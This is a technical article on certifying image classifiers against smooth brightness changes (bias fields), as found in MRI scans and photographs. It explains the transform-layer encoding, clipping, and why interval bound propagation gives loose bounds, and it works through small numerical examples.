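# Certified robustness of neural networks to bias fields and other smooth input changes

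## Background: robustness, certificates and bias fields

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the kind of animal in a photograph or the type of tumour in a brain scan. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which can return a different label when the picture changes in a way that no person would think important. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to prove that the label of a given picture stays the same under every change in a given range.

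Most of this work deals with small, independent noise in every pixel. A bias field is instead a smooth variation of brightness across the whole image, such as uneven lighting in a photograph or the shading that a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner adds. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for checking trained networks against bias fields. *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) studies how to train networks so that their robustness to bias fields can be proved. It compares interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper number for each neuron through the network, with symbolic interval propagation, which carries linear formulas.

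### Networks, scores and margins

The networks considered here alternate between linear layers and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A linear layer maps a vector x to Wx + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are fixed after training. A ReLU replaces each negative entry with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The first layer receives the pixel intensities, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The last layer returns one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

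For an image x whose correct class is y, the margin against another class j is f_y(x) − f_j(x), the difference between the two classes' scores. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the network classifies the image correctly if all nine are positive. Suppose a network scores a scan 4.1 for the correct tumour type and 2.6 for the runner-up, a margin of 1.5. If shading lowers the first score by 1.0 and raises the second by 0.7, the margin drops to −0.2 and the network predicts the wrong type. The network is robust on an image if no change in the allowed range can push any margin to zero or below.

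### Where bias fields come from

An MRI scanner sends radio waves into the body and uses coils to record the signal that comes back. The coils pick up signal better from some points than from others, so the image is shaded unevenly. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Preprocessing for Robust Spinal Cord Segmentation in Cervical Myelopathy* lists uneven coil sensitivity, imperfections in the radio-frequency field and the patient's position as causes of this shading. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025) adds eddy currents, which arise when the scanner switches its magnetic gradients, and says the effect is usually 10–20% across the image. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* reproduces a brain scan in which the left side looks darker than the right for no anatomical reason.

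Hospitals and researchers routinely correct for bias fields. The common tool, N4, treats the recorded image as the true image multiplied by a smooth field. It takes logarithms to turn the product into a sum, fits the field with smooth spline curves, and divides the image by the result. The correction is an estimate because nobody has a copy of the scan without the field. Simko, Löfstedt and colleagues (2022), in *MRI bias field correction with an implicitly trained CNN*, give this as the reason that bias fields are hard to remove. Some shading is therefore likely to remain when the scan is passed to a neural network.

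A window on one side of a room or a lamp near one corner of the frame produces similar shading in photographs. Henriksen and Lomuscio model both cases with a smooth function of pixel position, in practice a low-order polynomial, that multiplies the pixel intensities or is added to them. The simplest bias fields are uniform changes of brightness and contrast, where the function is constant across the image.

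### How much harm the shading does

The measured harm from bias fields is modest on average. Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, trained nnU-Net, a standard network for outlining structures in medical scans, to find brain tumours, and then multiplied 271 held-out scans by a synthetic bias field. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with an expert's outline from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). At the strongest setting, a peak change of 80%, the mean score fell from 0.900 to 0.882. The rise in calibration error, the gap between the network's confidence and its actual hit rate, is more troubling. It rose by about 25%, while the network's own uncertainty rose by only about 5%, which gave almost no warning of the extra mistakes.

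Artefacts can degrade a network's output much more for individual patients than on average. *Assessing the robustness and clinical evaluation of a deep−learning segmentation model* (Schanne, Cuenot and colleagues, 2026) applied six artefacts to combined PET and CT scans of 50 people with head and neck cancer. Bias fields and spike noise did the most damage, and in some cases the network's outline of a lymph-node tumour disappeared.

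There are three reasons to give these results somewhat less weight. An 80% swing is at least four times the ordinary scanner effect. Both studies concern segmentation, whereas Henriksen and Lomuscio certify whole-image labels. Noise may well be the bigger problem in practice. *ROOD-MRI* (Boone, Biparva and colleagues, 2022) found that bias fields lowered a segmentation network's Dice score by 0.04 to 0.08 on three brain tasks, while scanner noise lowered it by 0.38 to 0.52. These figures are weighted averages over five severities.

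For natural scenes, the evidence on whether lighting changes cause failures is mixed. In the simulations of *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026), an attack chose the settings of a spotlight shining on a robot's workspace. The success rate of OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, fell from 84.0% to as low as 1.6% on one set of tasks. (A spotlight has sharper edges than a low-order polynomial can represent, so this is a related case.) *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested a real robot arm. An 11.5-fold drop in room light changed the average brightness of the front camera's image by only 3%, because the camera adjusted itself. The experiment detected no change in the robot's success, but it could not rule out a drop of ten percentage points. Automatic exposure does protect against uniform dimming,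 but it normally sets one gain for the whole frame, so it does not remove a gradient from one side of the picture to the other.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Shet and colleagues drew one random field for each severity and applied it to every scan. This is a sensible design because the scans then differ only in anatomy, but it leaves all other fields of equal strength untested. Drawing a thousand more would help somewhat, but the possible fields form a continuum, so no finite sample can include them all.

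An attack does better than random sampling because it searches for harmful perturbations. It computes how a margin responds to a small change in the perturbation, steps in the direction that lowers the margin, and repeats. *Bias Field Poses a Threat to DNN-based X-Ray Recognition* (2020) used this approach on chest X-rays to look for bias fields that would fool three standard networks. In *When Lighting Deceives* (2025), random simulated lights lowered the score of LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures, from 78.60 to 69.04, and the most damaging lighting the attack found lowered it to 63.73.

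A successful attack produces an input on which the network fails, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the network is robust. The search may have stalled at a perturbation where the margin is small but positive, even though the margin is negative elsewhere. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the resulting cycle, in which researchers build a defence against the known attacks and others break it with a new one. Adversarial training, which adds the output of attacks to the training images, has the same weakness. Henriksen and Lomuscio note that networks trained this way often resist the attacks used in training better than they resist others.

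A certificate is a proof that, for one image and one perturbation set, each margin stays positive under every perturbation in the set, including those that no test or attack has tried. It does not cover other images or changes outside the set, such as a hard-edged shadow when the set contains only smooth fields.

Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate in deployment guarantees only that the predicted label will not change, and that label may be wrong. Their extreme example is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, which makes it certifiable everywhere but useless. Researchers can avoid this problem on a test set with known labels by counting only the images that the network classifies correctly, but a hospital has no known label for a new scan.

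### Why pixelwise noise describes shading poorly

The value of a certificate depends on its perturbation set. The usual choice is pixelwise noise, which lets every pixel change independently by up to a fixed radius ε. Mathematicians call this set an l-infinity ball, and some papers call it "white noise". Much of its popularity comes from convenience, since verification tools accept a separate lower and upper limit for each pixel as input.

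A bias field changes neighbouring pixels by nearly the same amount. If it darkens a region by 20%, a pixel of intensity 0.8 loses 0.16, or about 41 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. A pixelwise ball needs a radius of 41 steps to contain the shaded image, but it then also contains every image in which adjacent pixels change by 41 steps in opposite directions, which looks like heavy static. A network may handle the shading but fail on the static, in which case it is not robust over the whole ball and no proof exists. A proof becomes feasible with a radius of two or three steps, but that ball no longer contains the shaded image.

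In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam tested very small medical classifiers against pixelwise noise of at most 5 steps and uniform brightness shifts of up to 5 or 10 steps. On one chest X-ray network, their two verification tools found 23 counterexamples for brightness and one for noise. They take this as a sign that networks which pass the standard noise test may still be sensitive to plausible changes in exposure. That seems right, but brightness shifts are no more dangerous than noise at a given radius. A uniform shift of up to 5 steps is a special case of pixelwise noise of up to 5 steps, so any such shift that breaks the network is also a failure under noise. The difference in counterexamples probably comes from the larger shifts. A coupled perturbation can include large changes to pixel values without also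 letting each pixel vary independently.

A bias field extends this coupling from one shared number to several, called its coefficients. A third-order field on a two-dimensional image has 16 coefficients, while the image has thousands of pixels. The perturbation set is a box of allowed coefficient values, and the radius ε determines its size.

### Bounds, verifiers and the terms of comparison

Finding the exact smallest margin over a perturbation set usually takes too much computation, so most methods compute a lower bound on it. The bound is sound if it never exceeds the true minimum, and tight if it comes close. If the true minimum is 0.5, bounds of 0.3 and −2 are both sound, but only the positive one proves the image safe. Attacks give an upper bound on the minimum, because any perturbed image they find has a margin at or above it.

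The same vocabulary applies to verifiers, the programs that issue certificates. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) calls a verifier sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can certify every true one. An incomplete verifier works from over-estimates of what the network can output, so it may return "unknown" for an image that is safe. A complete verifier will settle every case given enough time, but it often runs out of time first. In DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam's study, the complete verifier Marabou, with a limit of 120 seconds per case, left 71 of 320 cases unresolved. A second tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines bounds with a search over subcases, resolved 68 of those 71.

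Theoretical soundness also assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of the computer's operations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier they tested. Ordinary networks do not contain such detectors, but strictly speaking a certificate covers the idealised network, not the running program. This limitation applies to both interval methods and related symbolic methods.

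Certified training uses the bounds while the network is learning. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives poor answers. Certified training also reduces an upper bound on the worst loss over the perturbation set, which moves the weights towards values for which proofs succeed.

Interval and symbolic methods can be compared on tightness, certified accuracy and training overhead. Tightness is the distance between a computed bound and the true extreme value, for the same network and perturbation set. Certified accuracy, which Henriksen and Lomuscio call certified robustness, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves safe over the whole perturbation set. A tighter verifier can raise this figure without any change to the network's weights, so a fair comparison of two training methods uses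 the same verifier for both. Certified accuracy should also be reported with ordinary test accuracy, because training can often raise one at the expense of the other. Training overhead is the time and memory that computing the bounds adds to training. A verifier computes its bounds once per image, whereas certified training recomputes them for each image on every one of hundreds of passes through the data, so a delay that is trivial in verification can make training impractical.

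## Writing a bias field as a linear layer

Verifiers usually take a range of values for each pixel, which cannot express how neighbouring pixels change together. Ranges for the bias field's coefficients can express this if the network takes those coefficients as its input. *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* adds a linear layer in front of the network to make this possible, and implements the method in a verifier called VeriNetBF. Henriksen and Lomuscio use the same layer for training.

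### The polynomial and its coefficients

In one dimension, a bias field of order k gives pixel i of n the value

B_i(a) = a_0 + a_1(i/n) + a_2(i/n)² + … + a_k(i/n)^k.

The fraction i/n is the pixel's position, which runs from just above 0 at one end to 1 at the other. For an image with n rows and m columns, each term multiplies a power of the vertical position by a power of the horizontal position:

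B_ij(a) = Σ a_{t,g} (i/n)^t (j/m)^g, where t and g each run from 0 to k.

This sum has (k + 1)² coefficients, or 16 for a third-order field. Its highest term, (i/n)³(j/m)³, has a total degree of six. Some imaging software, such as the medical image analysis library ITK, caps the total degree instead, so a two-dimensional field of degree three has only 10 coefficients. A third-order field in Henriksen and Lomuscio's sense is therefore more flexible than a third-order field in such software.

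Sixteen inputs is still very few compared with the number of pixels. In *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) describe a contest between verifiers that included a bias-field task on images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. This task had 16 inputs, whereas tasks with pixelwise noise on images of the same size had about 3,100 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The brain scans that Henriksen and Lomuscio use have 128 × 128 pixels, or 16,384. Having only 16 inputs for a colour photograph implies that the same field scales red, green and blue, so the task covers uneven white light but not light from a coloured lamp.

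### From the field to the perturbed image

The bias field transform combines a multiplicative field with an additive one:

T(x; a_m, a_a) = x ⊙ B(a_m) + B(a_a).

Here x is the original image, a_m and a_a are the coefficients of the two fields, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The image is unchanged when the constant term of the multiplicative field is 1 and all other coefficients are 0. Two third-order fields would have 32 coefficients in total, but Henriksen and Lomuscio's experiments use only the multiplicative field.

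The standard model of MRI shading is multiplicative. Hou (2006), in *A Review on MR Image Intensity Inhomogeneity Correction*, points out that it closely resembles the usual model of a photograph, in which the recorded brightness is the illumination times the reflectance of the surface. Methods for removing shading from one kind of image can therefore be used on the other, and it is reasonable to use one transform for both brain scans and photographs.

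With order zero, each field is a single number and the transform becomes x' = cx + d, where c controls the contrast and d the brightness. For example, with c = 1.2 and d = −0.1, pixels of 0.50 and 0.75 become 0.50 and 0.80, so the gap between them grows from 0.25 to 0.30. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses the same formula for brightness and contrast when verifying networks that control a system from camera images.

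### Building the transform layer

The transform multiplies the image by the field. A certificate concerns a single image, and when that image is fixed, the perturbed image is a linear function of the field's coefficients. The transform is not linear if both the image and the field can vary.

Take a row of four pixels, x = (0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5), and a first-order multiplicative field a_0 + a_1(i/4). The positions are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Multiplying the pixels by these positions gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.45, 0.5), and the perturbed row is

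a_0 · (0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) + a_1 · (0.2, 0.2, 0.45, 0.5).

With a_0 = 1 and a_1 = −0.2, the field darkens the row by 5% at the left and 20% at the right, and the formula gives (0.76, 0.36, 0.51, 0.40). The two vectors do not depend on the coefficients, so they can be the columns of a fixed matrix.

The general construction works in the same way. Let b^t be the vector of all pixel positions raised to the power t. For an image x, the matrix of the transform layer is

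W_x = [x ⊙ b^0, …, x ⊙ b^k, b^0, …, b^k].

The matrix W_x has one row per pixel and one column per coefficient. The first k + 1 columns belong to the multiplicative field and the others to the additive field. In two dimensions, each column holds one of the products (i/n)^t(j/m)^g, and the multiplicative field's columns are also multiplied by the image. Multiplying W_x by the list of coefficients produces the perturbed image.

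For a CIFAR-10 image and 16 multiplicative coefficients, the matrix has 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 entries. This is a modest addition to the contest network, which has about 363,000 parameters including the transform layer. The matrix contains the image, so verification requires a new matrix for every image. During training, each image in a batch also has its own transform layer, but all the images share the weights of the classifier that follows it, and the optimiser adjusts only those weights.

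### Why the two problems are equivalent

Write N for the original network and N_x for the network with the transform layer in front, so that N_x(a) = N(W_x a). Its input is the list of coefficients a, and its outputs are the same class scores as before. Let A be the box of allowed coefficients. Bias field robust training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over a in A of L(N(T(x; a)), y) ],

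where L is the loss and y is the correct class of x. The inner maximum is the worst loss that any allowed field can cause on that image. Henriksen and Lomuscio's theorem states that replacing N(T(x; a)) with N_x(a) leaves the problem unchanged.

By definition, N_x(a) = N(W_x a), and the matrix is constructed so that W_x a = T(x; a). N_x therefore returns the same scores on a as N does on T(x; a), for every a, so the losses, their maximum over A and the minimum over θ all agree. The same argument applies to certificates, since N keeps its answer on x under every field in the box exactly when N_x keeps its answer for every a in A.

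The new problem has the same form as ordinary robustness to pixelwise noise, with coefficients in place of pixels, so any method that accepts a box of inputs can work on it without modification. The layer adds no error, because it produces exactly the set of shaded images. Any looseness in the bounds comes from how a method propagates them through the combined network.

*Medical Imaging*, a VeriVITAL tutorial for the verification tool NNV, uses a simpler encoding. It multiplies the scan by a lower and an upper field and gives the verifier the resulting interval for each pixel. These intervals contain the result of every smooth field between the two limits, so a successful proof covers all of those fields. But each pixel can vary independently, as with pixelwise noise, so the proof will often fail. The transform layer also uses independent input limits, but it applies them to the coefficients,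 and its weights couple the pixels. Similar layers exist for blur and some kinds of warping.

### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

A multiplier of 1.4 turns a pixel of 0.9 into 1.26, which is outside the usual intensity scale. Henriksen and Lomuscio therefore place a clipping layer directly after the transform layer:

clip(z) = −(ReLU(−ReLU(z) + 1) − 1).

The inner ReLU replaces negative values with 0. The formula then subtracts the result from 1 and applies the outer ReLU, which gives 0 for anything that was above 1. Finally, it subtracts that output from 1. An input of 1.26 becomes 1.26, then −0.26, then 0, and finally 1. An input of −0.2 becomes 0, then 1, then 1, and finally 0. An input of 0.4 comes out unchanged. The formula uses only linear steps and ReLUs, so a verifier that handles the classifier can also handle the clipping.

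Clipping adds two ReLUs per pixel value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and 32,768 for one of the brain scans. Each total is about a tenth of the number of ReLUs in the classifier that Henriksen and Lomuscio train on those images (their medium-sized one for CIFAR-10). They attribute the relatively long training times on brain scans mainly to the transform and clipping layers, which grow with image size.

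Clipping with ReLUs can also loosen the bounds. A ReLU is unstable if its input can be either negative or positive within the perturbation set. A symbolic method must enclose the output of an unstable ReLU between two straight lines, and the gap between them makes the bounds less tight. Many of the clipping ReLUs are stable, however. A multiplicative field with a positive multiplier cannot make a pixel negative, so the inner ReLU is always stable. The outer ReLU is unstable only if the field can push the pixel above 1. If the field can brighten a pixel by up to 12%, this affects pixels brighter than about 0.89. At 40% the threshold drops to about 0.71, so the loosening increases with the radius and is greatest for bright pictures. The black background of a brain scan does not contribute, because zero times any multiplier is zero.

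Clipping is convenient, and for photographs it is also realistic, because an overexposed camera pixel stops at its maximum value too. It is less realistic for MRI, where the intensity scale is arbitrary and software usually rescales a scan after recording it. With rescaling, a bright patch may darken the rest of the image instead of saturating, and the clipping layer does not represent this effect.

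### What the coefficient box allows

Henriksen and Lomuscio let the constant term of the multiplicative field vary between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Each of the other 15 coefficients may vary between −ε/15 and ε/15, so that together these 15 terms change the multiplier by at most ε.

The effect differs from place to place. Write p = i/n and q = j/m for a pixel's position. The largest deviation of the multiplier from 1 occurs when all 16 coefficients move as far as possible in the same direction, and it equals

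ε + (ε/15) · [(1 + p + p² + p³)(1 + q + q² + q³) − 1].

At the origin corner, which is the top left in the usual numbering, p and q are close to 0, so the bracket is also close to 0. At the opposite corner, p and q are both 1, the bracket equals 4 × 4 − 1 = 15, and the deviation is 2ε.

| Position in the image | Largest deviation | With ε = 0.06 | With ε = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin corner | ε | 6% | 40% |
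| Centre | 1.17ε | 7% | 47% |
| The two side corners | 1.2ε | 7.2% | 48% |
| Opposite corner | 2ε | 12% | 80% |

Most of this deviation comes from the constant term, which changes the whole image uniformly. The 15 position-dependent terms can move the multiplier by only about 0.22ε, averaged over the image. A certificate for this box therefore mainly covers uniform contrast changes, combined with a limited amount of shading.

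The allowed shading is also lopsided. The multiplier can differ by ε between the origin corner and the opposite corner, and by less between any other two points. From left to right, it can change by 0.8ε along the bottom edge but only 0.2ε along the top edge. The centre can differ from the average of the four corners by at most about 0.18ε, so the box allows very little of the darkening towards the corners that many camera lenses produce. These limits come from measuring positions from one corner, not from anything physical, so turning the picture upside down would change the shading that the same box allows.

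The practical effect of these limits depends on ε. The contest task used ε = 0.06, which allows the multiplier to differ by at most 6% across an image. Scanners ordinarily produce a 10–20% effect, so this box leaves out much of their normal shading. Henriksen and Lomuscio train with radii from 1 to 40 but give no unit. Taken literally, a radius of 40 would allow multipliers from −39 to 41 even at the origin corner, so the radii must use another scale. Percentages seem the most likely, partly because 0.06 is a whole number of percent but not of 8-bit intensity steps. A radius of 40 would then mean ε = 0.40, which permits strong shading, whereas in 8-bit steps it would mean about 0.16.

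Even the larger box does not cover some of the bias fields simulated in medical imaging. *Structure and Smoothness Constrained Dual Networks for MR Bias Field Correction* (2025) tests its correction method on polynomial fields scaled to a range of 0.3 to 1.7. A field spanning that range varies by 1.4 between its darkest and brightest points, so covering it requires an ε of at least 1.4. A box that large would also include physically meaningless negative multipliers. These simulations are deliberately severe, though. According to *MRI Segmentation of the Human Brain*, trained experts can still read scans with 10–30% inhomogeneity. That range seems a sensible minimum for a classifier to withstand, and its upper end requires an ε of at least 0.3.

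### How well polynomials match real shading

MRI correction has long used low-order polynomials. *Quantitative Evaluation of Intensity Inhomogeneity Correction Methods for Structural MR Brain Images* compares four widely used programs, one of which, BrainVoyager, fits third-order polynomials by default. The paper tests orders from one to seven, because higher orders suit fields that vary more sharply. All four programs did better on a smooth simulated field typical of 1.5-tesla scanners than on a complex one typical of 7-tesla scanners. With the best settings, the lowest whole-brain error rose from 1.14 on the smooth field to 3.22 on the complex one. Stronger magnetic fields also produce stronger shading, so a third-order polynomial will probably fit worst on the scans where shading matters most.

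Much current software uses grids or splines instead. *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) places control points on a regular grid, joins them with smooth third-order splines, and takes the exponential of the result. In the medical imaging library TorchIO, the older transform, *RandomBiasField*, uses a polynomial of order three by default, with coefficients of up to 0.5. The newer *BiasField* draws random values on a coarse grid, interpolates between them, and takes the exponential. Changing one grid point affects only the nearby pixels, whereas changing one polynomial coefficient affects almost the whole image.

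*VHU-Net* (2025) offers some evidence that this local variation matters. It describes fields from TorchIO's older transform as closer to clinical scans than fields built from Legendre polynomials, which look smoother and more global. Both kinds of field start from polynomials, so the difference probably comes from the order, the size of the coefficients or the exponential, not from using polynomials in general. Coefficient size could plausibly explain a mismatch with the certified box too, because even at ε = 0.40 the box limits each position-dependent coefficient to about 0.027, roughly 1/19 of TorchIO's default maximum.

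The transform layer works for any field that is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, not only polynomials, because each pattern, multiplied by the image, can form one column of the matrix. Spline patterns would work, and so would polynomials centred on the middle of the image, which TorchIO uses in its older transform. Centring would remove the lopsidedness of the box without extra computation. A finer grid of splines needs more coefficients, however, and symbolic bounds require more computation as the number of inputs grows.

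The exponential is a greater obstacle because it makes the perturbed image a nonlinear function of the coefficients. For weak fields this hardly matters, since the exponential of 0.1 is 1.105 and the linear formula gives 1.1. At 0.5 the values are 1.65 and 1.5, a substantial difference. In principle, a verifier could treat the exponential as another activation function, much as several tools in the contest already handle the sigmoid. It would then have to bound the exponential separately for each pixel, which would make the result somewhat looser.

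Nobody knows how often real shading falls inside a given box, because the true field of a scan is unknown. Technicians can measure the scanner's contribution by imaging a uniform test object, but Hou notes that the contribution of the patient's body is hard to measure this way. A certificate does not cover a field even slightly outside the box. Allowing a small independent error in every pixel would cover such fields, but it would make each pixel an input again and return the problem to thousands of dimensions.

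## Interval bound propagation on a bias field

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a fast method that keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. However, IBP's bounds for bias fields are loose, as a network with two input pixels shows.

### The rule for one layer

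Suppose that a linear layer computes Wz + b, and that the entries of z lie between the lower limits l and the upper limits u. Let W₊ keep the positive entries of W and W₋ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The limits on the layer's output are

l' = W₊l + W₋u + b and u' = W₊u + W₋l + b.

The lower limit combines W₊ with l and W₋ with u because a positive weight contributes least when its input is smallest, and a negative weight when its input is largest.

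Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use an equivalent form. They write each interval as a centre μ = (l + u)/2 and a radius r = (u − l)/2, which gives

μ' = Wμ + b and r' = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. This form needs two matrix multiplications per layer instead of four. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so IBP simply applies it to the lower and upper limits.

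IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. When Gowal and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, each training epoch took 3.5 seconds with IBP and 1.5 seconds without it. The amount of computation hardly depends on the order of the bias field, because extra coefficients only add columns to the transform layer's matrix.

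### The dependency problem

Take an image with two pixels, 0.6 and 0.4, and a brightness shift a between −0.1 and 0.1. The shifted pixels are p₁ = 0.6 + a and p₂ = 0.4 + a. The network has three hidden units and one margin:

- h₁ = ReLU(p₁ + p₂ − 0.5)
- h₂ = ReLU(p₁ + p₂ − 0.9)
- h₃ = ReLU(p₁ − p₂)
- margin = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − 0.4

The unit h₃ is an edge detector. The shift changes both pixels equally, so p₁ − p₂ is always 0.2. The unit h₁ equals 0.5 + 2a, and h₂ equals 0.1 + 2a as long as a is at least −0.05. In that range the 2a terms cancel and the margin is 0.2. When a is below −0.05, h₂ is zero and the margin is 0.3 + 2a, which falls to 0.1 at a = −0.1. The margin therefore stays between 0.1 and 0.2, so the shift never changes the network's prediction.

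IBP starts with the same pixel intervals, [0.5, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.5]. For p₁ − p₂, it computes a centre of 0.2 and a radius of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, although the true radius is zero.

| Quantity | True range | IBP range |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.3, 0.7] |
| h₂ | [0, 0.3] | [0, 0.3] |
| h₃ | 0.2 | [0, 0.4] |
| Margin | [0.1, 0.2] | [−0.4, 0.7] |

IBP gets the lower limit of −0.4 by combining values that cannot occur together. It takes h₁ from the darkest image, h₂ from the brightest, and h₃ from an image that no shift can produce, in which p₁ has darkened while p₂ has brightened. Since −0.4 is negative, IBP cannot certify the image.

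IBP treats neurons' values as if they could vary independently, even though the neurons share an input. This is called the dependency problem. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with the function 2x − x. For x between 0 and 1, the result is also between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. In the paper's example of a network that steers an aircraft away from an intruder, IBP gives an upper limit of 22 for an output that never exceeds 16. The output could reach 22 only if the intruder were at distance 6 for one neuron and at distance 4 for another.

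Each step of IBP is exact on its own, but error appears when a later layer combines neurons whose values are related. *InTAct* (2025), a paper on training networks on successive tasks, notes that interval bounds for one linear layer are exact because each input enters each output only once. According to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023), IBP also recovers the exact output interval of a ReLU but captures no relations between neurons.

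Henriksen and Lomuscio expect these relations to be especially strong for bias fields. So few coefficients determine every pixel that knowing the values of a few neurons makes it possible to infer a great deal about the others.

### A brightness shift becomes pixelwise noise

Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that IBP returns the same bounds for a brightness shift of up to ε as for pixelwise noise of radius ε. For a brightness shift, the transform layer computes x + a·**1**, where **1** is a column of ones. All its weights are positive, so the IBP rule gives the limits

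l' = x − ε**1** and u' = x + ε**1**.

These are exactly the limits that define pixelwise noise of radius ε around x. IBP passes only these limits to the next layer, so every later bound is also the same as for pixelwise noise.

IBP is sound, so if any image in the pixelwise noise set has a margin of zero or less, IBP's lower bound on the margin over that set cannot be positive. By the theorem, its lower bound for the brightness shift cannot be positive either. An IBP certificate against brightness shifts is therefore always a certificate against pixelwise noise of the same radius, and IBP cannot certify a network against the shifts if it withstands them but fails on the noise.

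The two-pixel network is of this kind. Noise of radius 0.1 can darken the first pixel to 0.5 and brighten the second to 0.5, which removes the edge. Then h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0.1 and h₃ = 0, so the margin is 0 and the network is not robust to this noise. IBP returns [−0.4, 0.7] for both perturbation sets, so it cannot distinguish the safe set from the unsafe one.

### Higher-order fields

Henriksen and Lomuscio remark that similar arguments apply to higher-order fields. In the transform layer, each coefficient appears once in the formula for each pixel, so IBP computes the exact range of every pixel. It then treats these ranges as independent, which replaces the set of smoothly shaded images with the smallest box that contains them.

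The only difference from the brightness case is that the radius varies from pixel to pixel. For a multiplicative field, it equals the pixel's intensity times the largest deviation of the multiplier at that position. A mid-grey pixel (0.5) at the centre of the image has a radius of about 9 steps on the 8-bit scale when ε = 0.06, and about 60 steps when ε = 0.40. For comparison, Gowal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 against pixelwise noise of 2 and 8 steps. Even the weak field used in the verification contest therefore gives much of a typical photograph a larger radius than IBP is normally used with.

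The transform layer therefore gives pure IBP no advantage over giving each pixel its own interval, as in the NNV tutorial. It helps only methods that keep track of the coefficients after the first layer.

The benefit can be large for such methods. In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) placed similar layers in front of trained networks for changes in hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation. They ran verifiers based on linear bounds with these layers and compared the results with those for an equivalent set of pixelwise noise. The layers increased the certified range by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. This is only a rough guide to bias fields, since a change of hue or a rotation can alter individual pixels far more than mild shading does. If IBP had been used instead of those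 verifiers, the layers would not have increased the certified range for a pure brightness shift.

### Merging the first two layers

A remedy that takes little computation is to merge the transform layer with the classifier's first linear layer. The two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single one with matrix W₁W_x. IBP is exact for one linear layer, so merging gives the exact range of each input to the first ReLUs.

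In the two-pixel example, the inputs to the three ReLUs become 0.5 + 2a, 0.1 + 2a and 0.2. IBP now computes h₃ as exactly 0.2, and its bounds on the margin tighten from [−0.4, 0.7] to [−0.2, 0.5]. The lower bound remains negative because IBP still combines the smallest h₁, at a = −0.1, with the largest h₂, at a = 0.1. Merging cannot remove this error because the ReLUs separate the hidden units from the margin. A symbolic method, which keeps a in its formulas past the ReLUs, finds the true minimum of 0.1.

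*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a general formula for the effect of merging. For two linear layers, the best possible box has radius |W₂W₁|r, while layer-by-layer IBP gives |W₂||W₁|r. The first radius can be smaller because positive and negative terms in the product W₂W₁ can cancel before the absolute value is taken, whereas layer-by-layer IBP takes the absolute value of every weight first.

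Gowal and colleagues use the same technique at the output end of the network. They merge the last linear layer with the subtraction of class scores that defines the margin, and report a small but consistent improvement. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still includes this step. The two-pixel example also includes it, because it computes the margin directly from the hidden units.

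With a bias field, the clipping layer prevents merging at the input, because its ReLUs separate the transform from the classifier's first linear layer. This is the only way clipping makes IBP less precise. IBP loses no precision on the clipping itself, since *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* proves that IBP exactly bounds a step function with the same structure as the clipping formula.

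A partial merge should still be possible. If no allowed field can push a pixel outside the range from 0 to 1, clipping has no effect on that pixel, and a program can skip the clipping there. Both pixels in the example qualify, since they stay between 0.3 and 0.7. At ε = 0.06, all but the brightest pixels qualify. At ε = 0.40, a pixel must be darker than about 0.68 at the centre, or 0.56 at the most strongly affected corner, to qualify. Henriksen and Lomuscio describe no such shortcut. It would also add computation, because the merged matrix requires passing each of the 16 field patterns through the first layer, and training would have to repeat this for every image whenever the weights change.

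### How looseness grows with depth

Merging fixes the dependency problem for only one pair of layers, and the problem recurs at each later layer. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that chained computations amplify the problem, which makes deep networks particularly vulnerable to it.

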